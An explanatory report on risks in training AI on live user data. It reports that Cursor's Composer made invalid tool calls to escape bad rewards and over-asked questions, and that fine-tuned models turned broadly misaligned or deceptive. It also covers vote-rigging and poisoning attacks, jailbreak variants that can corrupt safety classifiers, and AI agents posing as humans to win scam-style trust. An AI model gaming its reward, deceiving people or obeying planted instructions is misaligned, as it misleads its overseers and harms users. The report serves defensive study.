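A company that retrains often can correct mistakes quickly but has less time to check its training data. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, retrains its coding model Composer on data from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dates from March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS.

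Cursor turns programmers' responses to Composer's work, such as keeping the code it wrote or sending an annoyed follow-up message, into rewards. Each round of training uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Cursor then tests the new version to make sure it isn't much worse, and releases it. The process takes about five hours.

In an A/B test, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues also report two failures.

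The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

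The first failure is a risk of filtering in general, because a rule that discards some examples also changes how training rewards the model for producing them. For example, if a chatbot company ignored all votes on conversations about politics, training on the remaining votes would not penalize bad answers about politics.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with live users, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when a model cheats. That is probably true of missing code and broken commands, but it is less true of faults that users can't see or don't mind. A program that skips a security check usually runs normally, so the programmer may keep it, which rewards the model for skipping the check. GPT-4o's users could see the flattery, and many liked it.

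Both of Cursor's failures came from the reward itself, and the company's write-up does not discuss users who try to corrupt the training. An attacker might use many accounts to accept insecure code. Because Cursor releases a new version every few hours, the attacker could see within a day whether the attempt had worked and adjust it. Training in large batches, as BlenderBot 3's developers did, prevents attackers from seeing results so quickly.

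### Limits on votes and voters

Bursztein's advice to cap what each account contributes applies to votes too. The best estimates of what this achieves come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that relies on users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts needed × price per account + votes × cost per vote + preparation

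In simulations, an attacker could move a model up or down the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. Without defences, this would cost about $440, nearly all of it for software that recognises which model wrote an answer.

The same formula shows why a limit on votes per account may do little alone against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. Suppose a provider counts at most five votes per account and an account costs a dollar. An attacker who needs 100 votes would pay $20 for 20 accounts. If the provider also trains on a random sample of one vote in a thousand, the attacker needs 100,000 votes and 20,000 accounts, which would cost $20,000 and be harder to hide. The limit and the random sample therefore work much better together. Neither study tested the combination on a chatbot, so this is only arithmetic.

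Chatbot Arena's researchers also tried to identify dishonest voters from how they voted. Their method caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite model wasn't involved, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a filter for suspicious votes reduced the effect of cheating, but the attacker's model still rose by more than six places.

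### Removing suspicious votes

The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* look odd because they supply the answer that the attacker later upvotes. A provider could discard votes where the answer mostly repeats text from the prompt, but that filter would also remove many honest votes, such as those from people who asked the model to correct a letter. A more precise filter would ask the model the underlying question several times without the rest of the prompt. If the upvoted claim never appears, the vote is probably weak evidence of how the model should answer that question. *LLM Hypnosis* doesn't test either filter, or any other defence.

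General statistical filters have done poorly on a related problem, detecting poisoned preference pairs used to train image generators. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several. With the filters set to reject 5% of clean pairs, the best one caught only 8.6% of the poisoned pairs.

Developers can also defend against reversed labels without finding the attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates how much a reversed label on each preference pair would change training. The effect is largest for pairs whose two answers differ most. If the developer expects at most 100 reversed labels, the method removes the 100 pairs with the largest possible effect, whether or not they look suspicious. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

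The method provably limits the damage, even from an attacker who knows about it. But it probably removes some honest pairs, possibly the most informative ones, so the model can get worse even when nobody attacks. The method helps most when the attacker targets the pairs with the largest effect. The guarantees apply to simple models, and the researchers tried only small versions of more complex ones. The guarantees also assume that the attacker reverses existing labels, but a chatbot user can add new votes on new prompts.

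### Delay, tests and rollback

Waiting before training on votes gives the provider time to spot a sudden wave of votes on one subject, but none of these studies measured how much this helps. Waiting is also a problem for a company like Cursor, which wants to train each version on that version's own output because older data makes training harder. With a new version every five hours, votes held for a week would come from more than 30 versions ago.

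Researchers have studied pre-release tests more closely, and the results are mostly discouraging. The general knowledge test in *LLM Hypnosis* did not detect the planted claims. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their manipulative models, and the scores were often no worse than before training. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful answers, the scores didn't change.

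The same study tested two ways to prevent the problem during training. Mixing in standard safety data, even at up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful advice. But it improved scores on the safety tests, so a developer could end up with a model that looks safer than it is. The other method used a second language model to remove conversations in which the answer seemed harmful. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then began talking users out of booking at all, which the second model was worse at recognising.

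Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. For votes, this suggests a test that would take fairly little work. Before release, the provider could ask the old and new models ordinary questions about the subjects that received the most new votes, and have someone check any answer that changed. This is a narrower version of the comparison Bursztein recommended for spam filters. It might catch a false claim that a general test would miss, because the attacker's votes would help determine which subjects the provider checked.

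Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Thursday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over such concerns even when users like the new model.

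A provider can roll back a model only after someone notices the fault, and flattery in a product with hundreds of millions of users is much easier to notice than one false claim about one company. A provider that retrains every five hours would have released about 19 versions in the four days that OpenAI took to begin its rollback. To choose a safe version, it would need a record of which votes went into each one. It would also have to delete the bad votes from its stored data, or the next training run could bring the fault back.

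## Safety classifiers retrained on attacks seen in use

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Companies can collect millions of votes on a chatbot's answers, but a new jailbreak may appear in the logs only once before other people copy it. If the developer waited for a few hundred examples before retraining its safety classifier, attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime.

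In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model write the missing examples. They note that attackers have publicly broken many defences within hours of release, so their method aims to recover quickly from a new attack rather than withstand every attack from the start.

### How Rapid Response works

1. The developer finds an attack that got through. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise a harmful answer after the chatbot has sent it.
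2. A language model summarises the attack's technique, then writes variants that use the same technique to ask for other harmful things. The researchers requested 1,000 variants per technique.
3. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on the original attacks and their variants, labelled harmful, and on an equal number of harmless requests. In the study, these came from WildChat.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's cut-off so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

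The researchers tested six attack techniques, such as writing a request in code or leading the chatbot towards a forbidden subject over several turns. They also tested an altered form of each technique that the classifier had not trained on. The classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, protected three chatbots.

Retraining after one example of each technique cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of the altered forms by 93.6%. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that succeeded before retraining, about 4 new attacks and 64 altered forms would succeed afterward. With five and 25 examples per technique, success rates generally fell further, although the first example had left little room for improvement.

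### Why variants help with rare attacks

Peng and colleagues also retrained the classifier without variants, repeating one example of each technique until the training set was equally large. Attacks, including the altered forms, then succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had trained on variants, so the benefit came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

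An attack might hide a request for bomb instructions in a film script. From that one example, the classifier could learn to react to the bomb, the film script or a particular phrase. Adding variants that use the same technique for different requests makes the technique easier to pick out.

A phone company that has recorded a new scam only once could use the same method. But the simulated calls showed that AI scammers differ from human ones, so the variants might train the detector on some tricks that no criminal uses.

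The method can't help with attacks that nobody notices. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on it alone where a single harmful answer could do serious damage, because at least one attack has to succeed before the developer can respond.

### Anthropic's safeguards report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a larger test of the method, on classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Successful attacks on such systems can be scarce. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight.

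Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its classifiers and split them in half by date. Training on variants of the earlier prompts lowered the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date resembles real use, where a classifier is trained on past attacks and is then used against new ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were not attacking the retrained classifier and could not adapt to it, so the figures probably overstate the protection against attackers who do adapt.

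The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to test, although deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless material. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data could correct this.

The report presents variants as one of several possible responses to an attack, but doesn't say how often Anthropic has retrained a classifier this way. In 2026, Anthropic described the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 more generally, as one layer of protection that might change in response to lessons from real use. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI has proposed a similar process that uses AI agents.

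### How variants multiply one person's influence

In Peng and colleagues' one-example test, the training set contained about 6,000 harmful prompts and 6,000 harmless ones. Each original attack was expanded into about 1,000 of the harmful prompts, or 8% of the data. Without variants, it would have been one example in 12,000. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a fault in a language model, so a single submission, once expanded into variants, could have a large effect.

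The original attack can make the retrained classifier worse even if the attacker never thought about retraining. If 1,000 variants of the attack are all film scripts, the classifier may start to block innocent screenwriters. The developer can counter this by adding harmless film scripts to the training data. The spam filter that learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam had a similar problem, although every label was correct.

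Huang and colleagues found that a small share of hostile submissions could corrupt a classifier retrained on attacks seen in use, and that the defences they tested reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

One precaution is to spread the variants over more originals. With 25 examples of a technique, each would need only 40 variants to make up the same 1,000, and would account for about 0.3% of the training set. This helps only if the examples come from different people. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A developer should treat those as a single original. Any limit on what one user can contribute should count the variants made from that user's submissions as well as the submissions themselves.

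A developer could also consider the source of an attack, requiring more evidence before training on an anonymous forum post than on a report from a researcher with a good record. Anthropic looks for attacks by paying researchers $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting certain jailbreaks, monitoring conversations, and hiring companies to watch public forums and black markets.

### Treating an attacker's text as material

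The model that writes the variants has to read text by people skilled at making language models misbehave. It should treat this text as material to work on and never as instructions to follow.

The first step is to keep the example attack separate from the developer's instructions. Peng and colleagues put the attack in the system prompt, the part of a model's input normally reserved for those instructions. This was convenient for an experiment, but a company would do better to put only its own instructions there and pass the attack separately as quoted text. Many models still sometimes follow instructions in quoted text, so the choice of model matters. In one test by Huang and colleagues, a model trained to ignore such instructions prevented the damage completely, though they caution that other researchers have defeated the same model with stronger attacks.

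The developer should therefore assume that the separation will sometimes fail. The writing model needs no internet access, no tools and no permission to change the training data. Its output can go into a holding area and be labelled "harmful" only after it passes further checks.

A stricter design would use two models. The first would read the attack and record its technique, language and number of turns in a short form. The second would write variants from the form without seeing the attack. This would leave the attacker much less room to influence the result, but a new technique might not fit the form, and new techniques are the reason for retraining. Neither study tested this design.

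The classifier is often a language model too and needs the same protection. Peng and colleagues found that a statement in a prompt about the prompt's own safety could influence how Llama Guard 2 classified it.

### Screening submissions before writing variants

A bad submission is easiest to remove before it becomes 1,000 examples. Huang and colleagues had a language model inspect each submission first. The model missed 10.3% of the hostile submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary jailbreaks. It missed 24.1% of one kind of hostile submission.

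Suppose a company receives 1,000 submissions, 20 of them hostile. At these average rates, the screening model would catch about 18 of the 20 and also flag about 37 ordinary jailbreaks. A person could read all 55 flagged submissions in a day or two. But the two it missed could become 2,000 training examples, so screening can't be the only check.

The researchers also tried to remove the hostile part of each flagged submission and keep the rest. This left nothing in 35% of the correctly flagged cases and left traces of the hostile part in 56%. Setting flagged submissions aside seems safer, and the company can still block the attack while someone examines the submissions.

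### Checking each variant against its original

Variants can go wrong even when no one interferes. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the writing model was supposed to produce a request for bomb instructions but wrote a request for a device that warns a community of an emergency. Another variant was supposed to be a question about how to break into a network but came out as a muddled question about making access secure.

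The researchers report many such failures and seem to have trained the classifier on them. Their training sets contained about as many variants as the model had attempted, so they can't have removed many failures. The classifier did well anyway, but each harmless variant labelled "harmful" makes false positives slightly more likely.

A second model could check each variant before training by answering three questions:

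- Does the variant ask for the harmful thing it was supposed to ask for?
- Does it use the same technique as the original?
- Does it introduce a subject, name or format that neither the original nor the assignment called for?

The emergency device fails the first question. The third question matters most for the batch as a whole. A certain company's name appearing in one variant may be a coincidence, but if it appears in 200 out of 1,000 and was not in the original, someone should find out why.

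The checking model also reads hostile text, so its answers should be limited to "yes" or "no". The check would be too strict if it rejected every variant that differed much from the original, because it would remove the variety that made the variants useful. Huang and colleagues did not include this kind of check among their defences, so how much it would help is unknown.

### Testing on harmless requests

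A retrained classifier can block nearly every attack by blocking too much, so the developer also has to test it on harmless requests. Peng and colleagues did this with WildChat and found that refusals rose only slightly. But this was a fairly easy test, because the harmless requests used in training also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably helped the classifier. Automatic filters had also removed inappropriate content from the version they used, so it probably contained few borderline requests. The increase in refusals was easy to see on Anthropic's biology questions, which were much closer to the subjects its classifiers block.

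An overall refusal rate can also hide a narrow fault. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless requests is about beekeeping, and the new classifier blocks every beekeeping request. The overall rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

Adjusting the cut-off could hide the fault entirely. If the classifier starts to block questions about beekeeping, a higher cut-off would return the overall refusal rate to its previous level by letting through other requests that used to be blocked. Beekeepers would still get no answers, and some of the newly admitted requests might be harmful.

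The developer therefore needs separate results for different subjects, formats, languages and names. As with votes, the developer can use the new training data to choose what to check. If a word or format is much more common in the variants than in ordinary harmless requests, the developer can compare the old and new classifiers on harmless requests that contain it.

The developer also needs a trusted test set, like the one spam engineers keep, that includes old attacks the previous classifier caught, because retraining can weaken protection against some attacks while strengthening it against others.

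### Where human review helps most

A person can't read every variant of every attack, but reviewers could read all the originals and a random sample of the variants. With 25 examples of each of six techniques, there would be 150 originals and 6,000 variants. If 30 of 1,000 variants are faulty, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 96% chance of reading at least one of them, though they still have to recognise the fault.

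Anthropic's adjustments to its classifiers often take between one and ten days, so a few hours of review would perhaps add little to the delay in most cases.

If an attack is already spreading, the developer could use a temporary rule during the review. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns and blocked any prompt that matched one. After one example per technique, these patterns cut attacks of the same form to less than a fifteenth of their earlier rate. They did worse than the retrained classifier on altered attacks, so they would not be a good permanent solution. But a reviewer can read a pattern and delete it if it blocks the wrong people, which is much harder to do with something a classifier has learned.

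### Who may train on flagged conversations

A company can retrain on an attack only if it has kept the conversation and is allowed to use it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the rules depend on the kind of account. This table shows them as of December 2026.

| Service | May flagged conversations train safety classifiers? | May they train the assistant? | How long does the company keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|
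| Claude, personal plans | Yes, even if the user has refused training | Yes with the user's permission, unclear without it | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, business plans and API | Not by default | Not by default | Up to 2 years |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | No separate rule | Yes, unless the user opts out | No separate limit |
| OpenAI API | Not by default | Not by default | Normally up to 30 days, longer if needed to prevent harm |

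An API lets other companies' software use a model directly.

Anthropic has the most explicit rule. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use personal chats flagged for safety review to improve how it detects violations and enforces its rules, including by training models for its Safeguards team. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that the privacy policy in force since July 2026 allows this even if the user has opted out.

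It is less clear whether Anthropic may also train Claude itself on such chats. A policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas permits using flagged chats for "model improvement" to detect harmful content, enforce policies or advance AI safety research. That could include training Claude to refuse more attacks, but the help page mentions only models for the Safeguards team.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its counterpart for businesses, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, say the company may keep the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. After two years, Anthropic may know that a classifier flagged a chat but no longer have the text to check whether it was right. A developer who might want to correct old labels should do so before the text is deleted.

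Since June 2026, Anthropic has required businesses that use its strongest models to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, including businesses that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. It did this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can read the conversations only in limited cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for some businesses. A forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes the company as promising not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. That wording seems to allow Anthropic to train safety classifiers on the data.

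OpenAI draws no such distinction between safety classifiers and other models. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI may train its models on personal chats unless the user opts out, with no exception for flagged ones. New chats should therefore stay out of training after an opt-out. If the user sends feedback on an answer, however, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI also lets authorised staff read chats to investigate abuse, and sends some content to outside companies for "data annotation and safety purposes". It doesn't say whether it trains classifiers on the resulting labels.

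OpenAI keeps API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, or longer if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to leave their content out of these logs, so an attack made through their products may leave no text to learn from.

Privacy rules can also make user-level filtering harder. Anthropic removes the user's identity from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback before using it, and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects honest users but makes it harder to notice when one person has sent 50 misleading votes.

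## What a model picks up from transcripts of deception

Training on jailbreaks teaches a safety classifier to flag them but may teach a chatbot to write them. Similarly, a model trained on scam calls could learn to talk like the scammer, even if the calls are real and correctly labelled "scam" and nobody is trying to poison the data.

### Recognising a scam and continuing one

Whether a model learns to write a scammer's lines depends on what it has to output during training. A classifier outputs only a label, so it gets no practice at writing those lines, even if it is a language model that could write them. A generative model learns to continue the text, so it does get that practice if it trains on the whole transcript. Putting a label in a separate field of the log doesn't prevent this.

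*ScamGPT-J* (2024) describes a model deliberately trained to predict a scammer's replies. Its developers trained it on synthetic scam conversations and wanted it to do badly in other conversations. Someone in a suspicious chat can compare the model's prediction with what the stranger writes next, and a close match suggests a scam. According to *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), the model mimicked the scammer in 14 of 16 scam conversations. A scammer with the same model could send its predictions to victims.

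### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to write scam messages could affect more than its conversations about money, because training on bad behaviour in one field can also change how a model behaves in unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and answered factual questions falsely. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

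The usual test asks open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model judges what share of answers are coherent but misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious. The results vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's share rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad medical advice, which raised its share from 0.08% to 19.75%. Training on the same number of insecure programs raised it only to 4.01%.

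In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find out why fine-tuning on bad advice made GPT-4o misaligned, researchers at OpenAI used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns. One pattern, which responds strongly to quotes from morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its early training text, and that training on bad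 advice makes a malicious character more prominent, along with that character's other habits.

A scammer is also a malicious character, so training a model to produce a scammer's lines could plausibly have the same effect. But in these experiments the harmful text was always the assistant's own answer to a user. In a scam transcript the caller says the harmful lines, and the developer can choose whether to train the model to produce them.

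### When the effect fails to appear

In one of Betley and colleagues' controls, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it and stated a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this data showed almost no misalignment on the usual questions. Betley and colleagues argue that a legitimate request explains the code without implying that the assistant had bad intentions.

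Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the control data and confirmed that its rate of misaligned answers was near zero on ordinary questions. But when they added a note about class materials and "legitimate purposes" to the questions, the rate rose to 7.1%. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3% with that note. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because the misalignment appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training data.

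The share of harmful data also matters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples and saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice was bad, but for code the share had to reach 75%. Standard tests can miss the problem even when the share is high. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, and it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate was 25% when the model was told to format its answers as Python code.

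Models that the OpenAI researchers trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but showed no broad misalignment. Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or already had a mild problem. Because that data was harmless, this result is weak evidence about the effects of training on recordings of human scammers.

### Four ways to prepare a scam call

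Suppose a caller claims to work for a bank and tells a customer, "Thieves are in your account. Move your savings to this safe one." The customer answers, "I'd rather ring the bank first." The caller replies, "There's no time for that." A developer could prepare this call for training in several ways:

| Safeguard | What the developer does with the call |
|---|---|
| None | Trains the model to predict all three lines |
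| Training only on the victim's turns | Shows the model all three lines, but trains it to predict only "I'd rather ring the bank first" |
| Marking who speaks and why | Adds a note: "Recording of a fraud, for training staff to recognise scams. The caller is a criminal." |
| Mixing in ordinary data | Leaves the call unchanged and adds harmless conversations to the training set |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds the instruction "You are a criminal who steals people's savings", and leaves it out when the model is in use |

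The experiments below used toxic posts, insecure code, bad advice and similar material, not scam dialogues, so their figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with scam calls.

**Training only on the victim's turns** changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −sum over all words of (*m* × log *p*)

The training loss is based on the probability the model gives to each of the victim's words, given everything before it in the call. The loss leaves out the scammer's words, so training doesn't directly make them more likely, but the model still reads them as context for the victim's answers.

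In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this method on toxic text from Reddit. They trained a small language model, OLMo 1B, on about 4 billion more tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training made the model write significantly more toxic text. Setting *m* to 0 for the toxic sentences prevented this increase, and the model's internal activity became a better indicator of whether a comment was toxic.

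The researchers also tried penalising the model for giving toxic words a high probability. The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. This side effect could be larger with romance scams, because most of a scammer's messages are friendly and the penalty would discourage friendly messages in general.

Prompting experiments provide better evidence than training experiments for marking who speaks and why. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice before asking unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as documents to consult. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers. Several other models showed no such difference.

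The protection was easy to undo. When the researchers asked Gemini to continue in the style of the documents, the rate rose from zero to 68%. The closest test for training itself is the control with a stated legitimate purpose. It worked on ordinary questions but left some conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1.

**Inoculation prompting** means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed this with a harmless habit. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. This is probably because the instruction already made Spanish likely, so training didn't have to change the model's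 general behaviour much.

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. This almost completely prevented emergent misalignment on the usual test questions. They suggest that stating a legitimate purpose works the same way.

**Mixing in ordinary data** did better than inoculation in a direct comparison. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% ordinary data to four harmful datasets, choosing the examples either at random or by the score

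(loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

A high score means that the misaligned models found a good answer much harder to predict than the aligned model did, so training on it should push a model away from misalignment. The researchers also removed refusals from the selected examples, because too many made the model less coherent. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers to general questions for Qwen2.5-7B, each from a single training run:

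| Harmful training data | No safeguard | Random ordinary data | Selected ordinary data | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.58% | 0.30% | 1.92% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 2.33% | 0.79% | 16.46% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 4.42% | 1.48% | 9.75% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 1.38% | 1.26% | 17.88% |

Inoculation worked better on a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters.

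Neither ordinary data nor inoculation stopped the model from learning the harmful task itself. On medical questions, about 52% of its answers were misaligned with or without these safeguards. Kaczér and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because they didn't want a safeguard to stop a model from learning what its developer was teaching it. For scam calls it is a serious drawback, because a model could behave well on every other subject and still ask for someone's savings in a conversation that resembles a scam. Training only on the victim's turns addresses this risk more directly.

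### Faults that come back

Inoculation can also leave a model with conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers together with an instruction to give them. When they used the instruction again after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself.

In another experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the unwanted behaviour back in some models. If scam training worked the same way, a bank that told its chatbot "You never steal people's savings" might make it more likely to steal them.

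Mixing harmless data into the training set doesn't reliably remove a trigger's effect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 2.5 that learned to give misaligned answers after a trigger. Raising the proportion of harmless data from 0% to 50% lowered the rate of misaligned answers after the trigger only from 22.8% to 19.2%.

Training on good examples afterwards seems more effective. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 120 examples of secure code to nearly eliminate misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. After Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary chat examples, a coding prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, but that was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

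A developer who trains on scam calls should ask the finished model questions unrelated to the calls, putting each one both normally and in the format of the training transcripts. If the answers are bad, removing a few calls from the training data may fix the problem. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data can identify them.

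### AI victims also learn to deceive

Training only on the victim's turns is still risky if the victim is a bot, because many of its lines are false. The bot may claim to have a job, a bank account and a forgotten password, and deny being a machine. A developer who fine-tunes it on its most successful calls is training it to deceive.

Experiments suggest that training a model on bad advice can make it dishonest in other settings. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict their own earlier answers when a prompt gives them a reason to. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score on one set of questions was 55.1 after training on good medical advice and 38.0 after training on bad. On a separate test, training on severely wrong medical advice raised the deception rate from 22.2% to 34.5%.

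In another experiment, the model trained on its own conversations with simulated users of an AI therapist, selected by the users' satisfaction scores. Its deception rate was 30.5% when 10% of the users had harmful or biased aims, compared with 27.9% when none did. This is weak evidence that a few such users make the model more deceptive, because the test appears to have only about 180 questions, which makes the difference about five answers. The rate was also lower, at 28.8%, when 20% of the users had such aims.

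An AI posing as a scam victim differs from these models because it deceives criminals to protect other people. If the training examples make that purpose clear, they resemble the control in which the user had a legitimate reason to request insecure code, so broad misalignment may be less likely. But a bot that has learned to deny being a machine could keep doing so if the company later used it for customer service.

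The company could avoid this by instructing an existing model to deceive instead of training one to do so. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and instructed them not to reveal that they were AI. The researchers asked each model five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times each, and none of the answers disclosed that it was. Such instructions don't change the model's parameters, so the developer can remove the instructions before using the model for anything else. If a company does train an AI victim, it should use that model only for scam calls.

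### What romance scammers already have

In a study presented at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, many of them victims of human trafficking. The operations run the scam described earlier as pig butchering, which the researchers call romance baiting.

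Scam operations already have scripts and detailed playbooks. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, largely by copying and pasting prepared messages. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies from a victim's chat history. Some groups also kept libraries of prompts that had worked well.

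The interviewees said cost was the main barrier to further automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to AI models. That could change as models get cheaper.

The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Both the human and AI partners followed an agenda based on scam playbooks. The agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also made typing errors, delayed its replies and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

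On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers complied with 46% of the AI agent's requests (about ten people) and 18% of the human partners' (about four). They also rated the AI agent as more trustworthy.

The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can build trust over a week without any fine-tuning on scam conversations. It doesn't show that AI is better at scamming than experienced criminals, because the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and the volunteers had agreed to chat with both for at least 15 minutes a day.

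### What a leak would add

Buckland warned that criminals might train AI on the methods of anti-scam bots, and leaked logs would make this easier. But a large scam operation would probably learn little from the scammers' lines in those logs, because it already has its own playbooks and chats, including chats with people who paid, which are missing from logs of AI victims.

A leaked model that writes scam messages could be especially useful to a small scam group without AI specialists. If the model were small enough to run on the group's own computers, the group would pay no API charges, and no provider could close its account. A large operation could probably get much the same result by fine-tuning a freely available model on its own chats.

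Scammers would probably gain more from a leaked detector. They could test a new script on it and change the wording until it passed, without the phone company seeing any of the attempts. From leaked logs of AI victims, they could also learn which names, stories and phrases the bots use. Scammers can already learn some of this by talking to the bots, but the logs would cover many more conversations and confirm which victims were machines.

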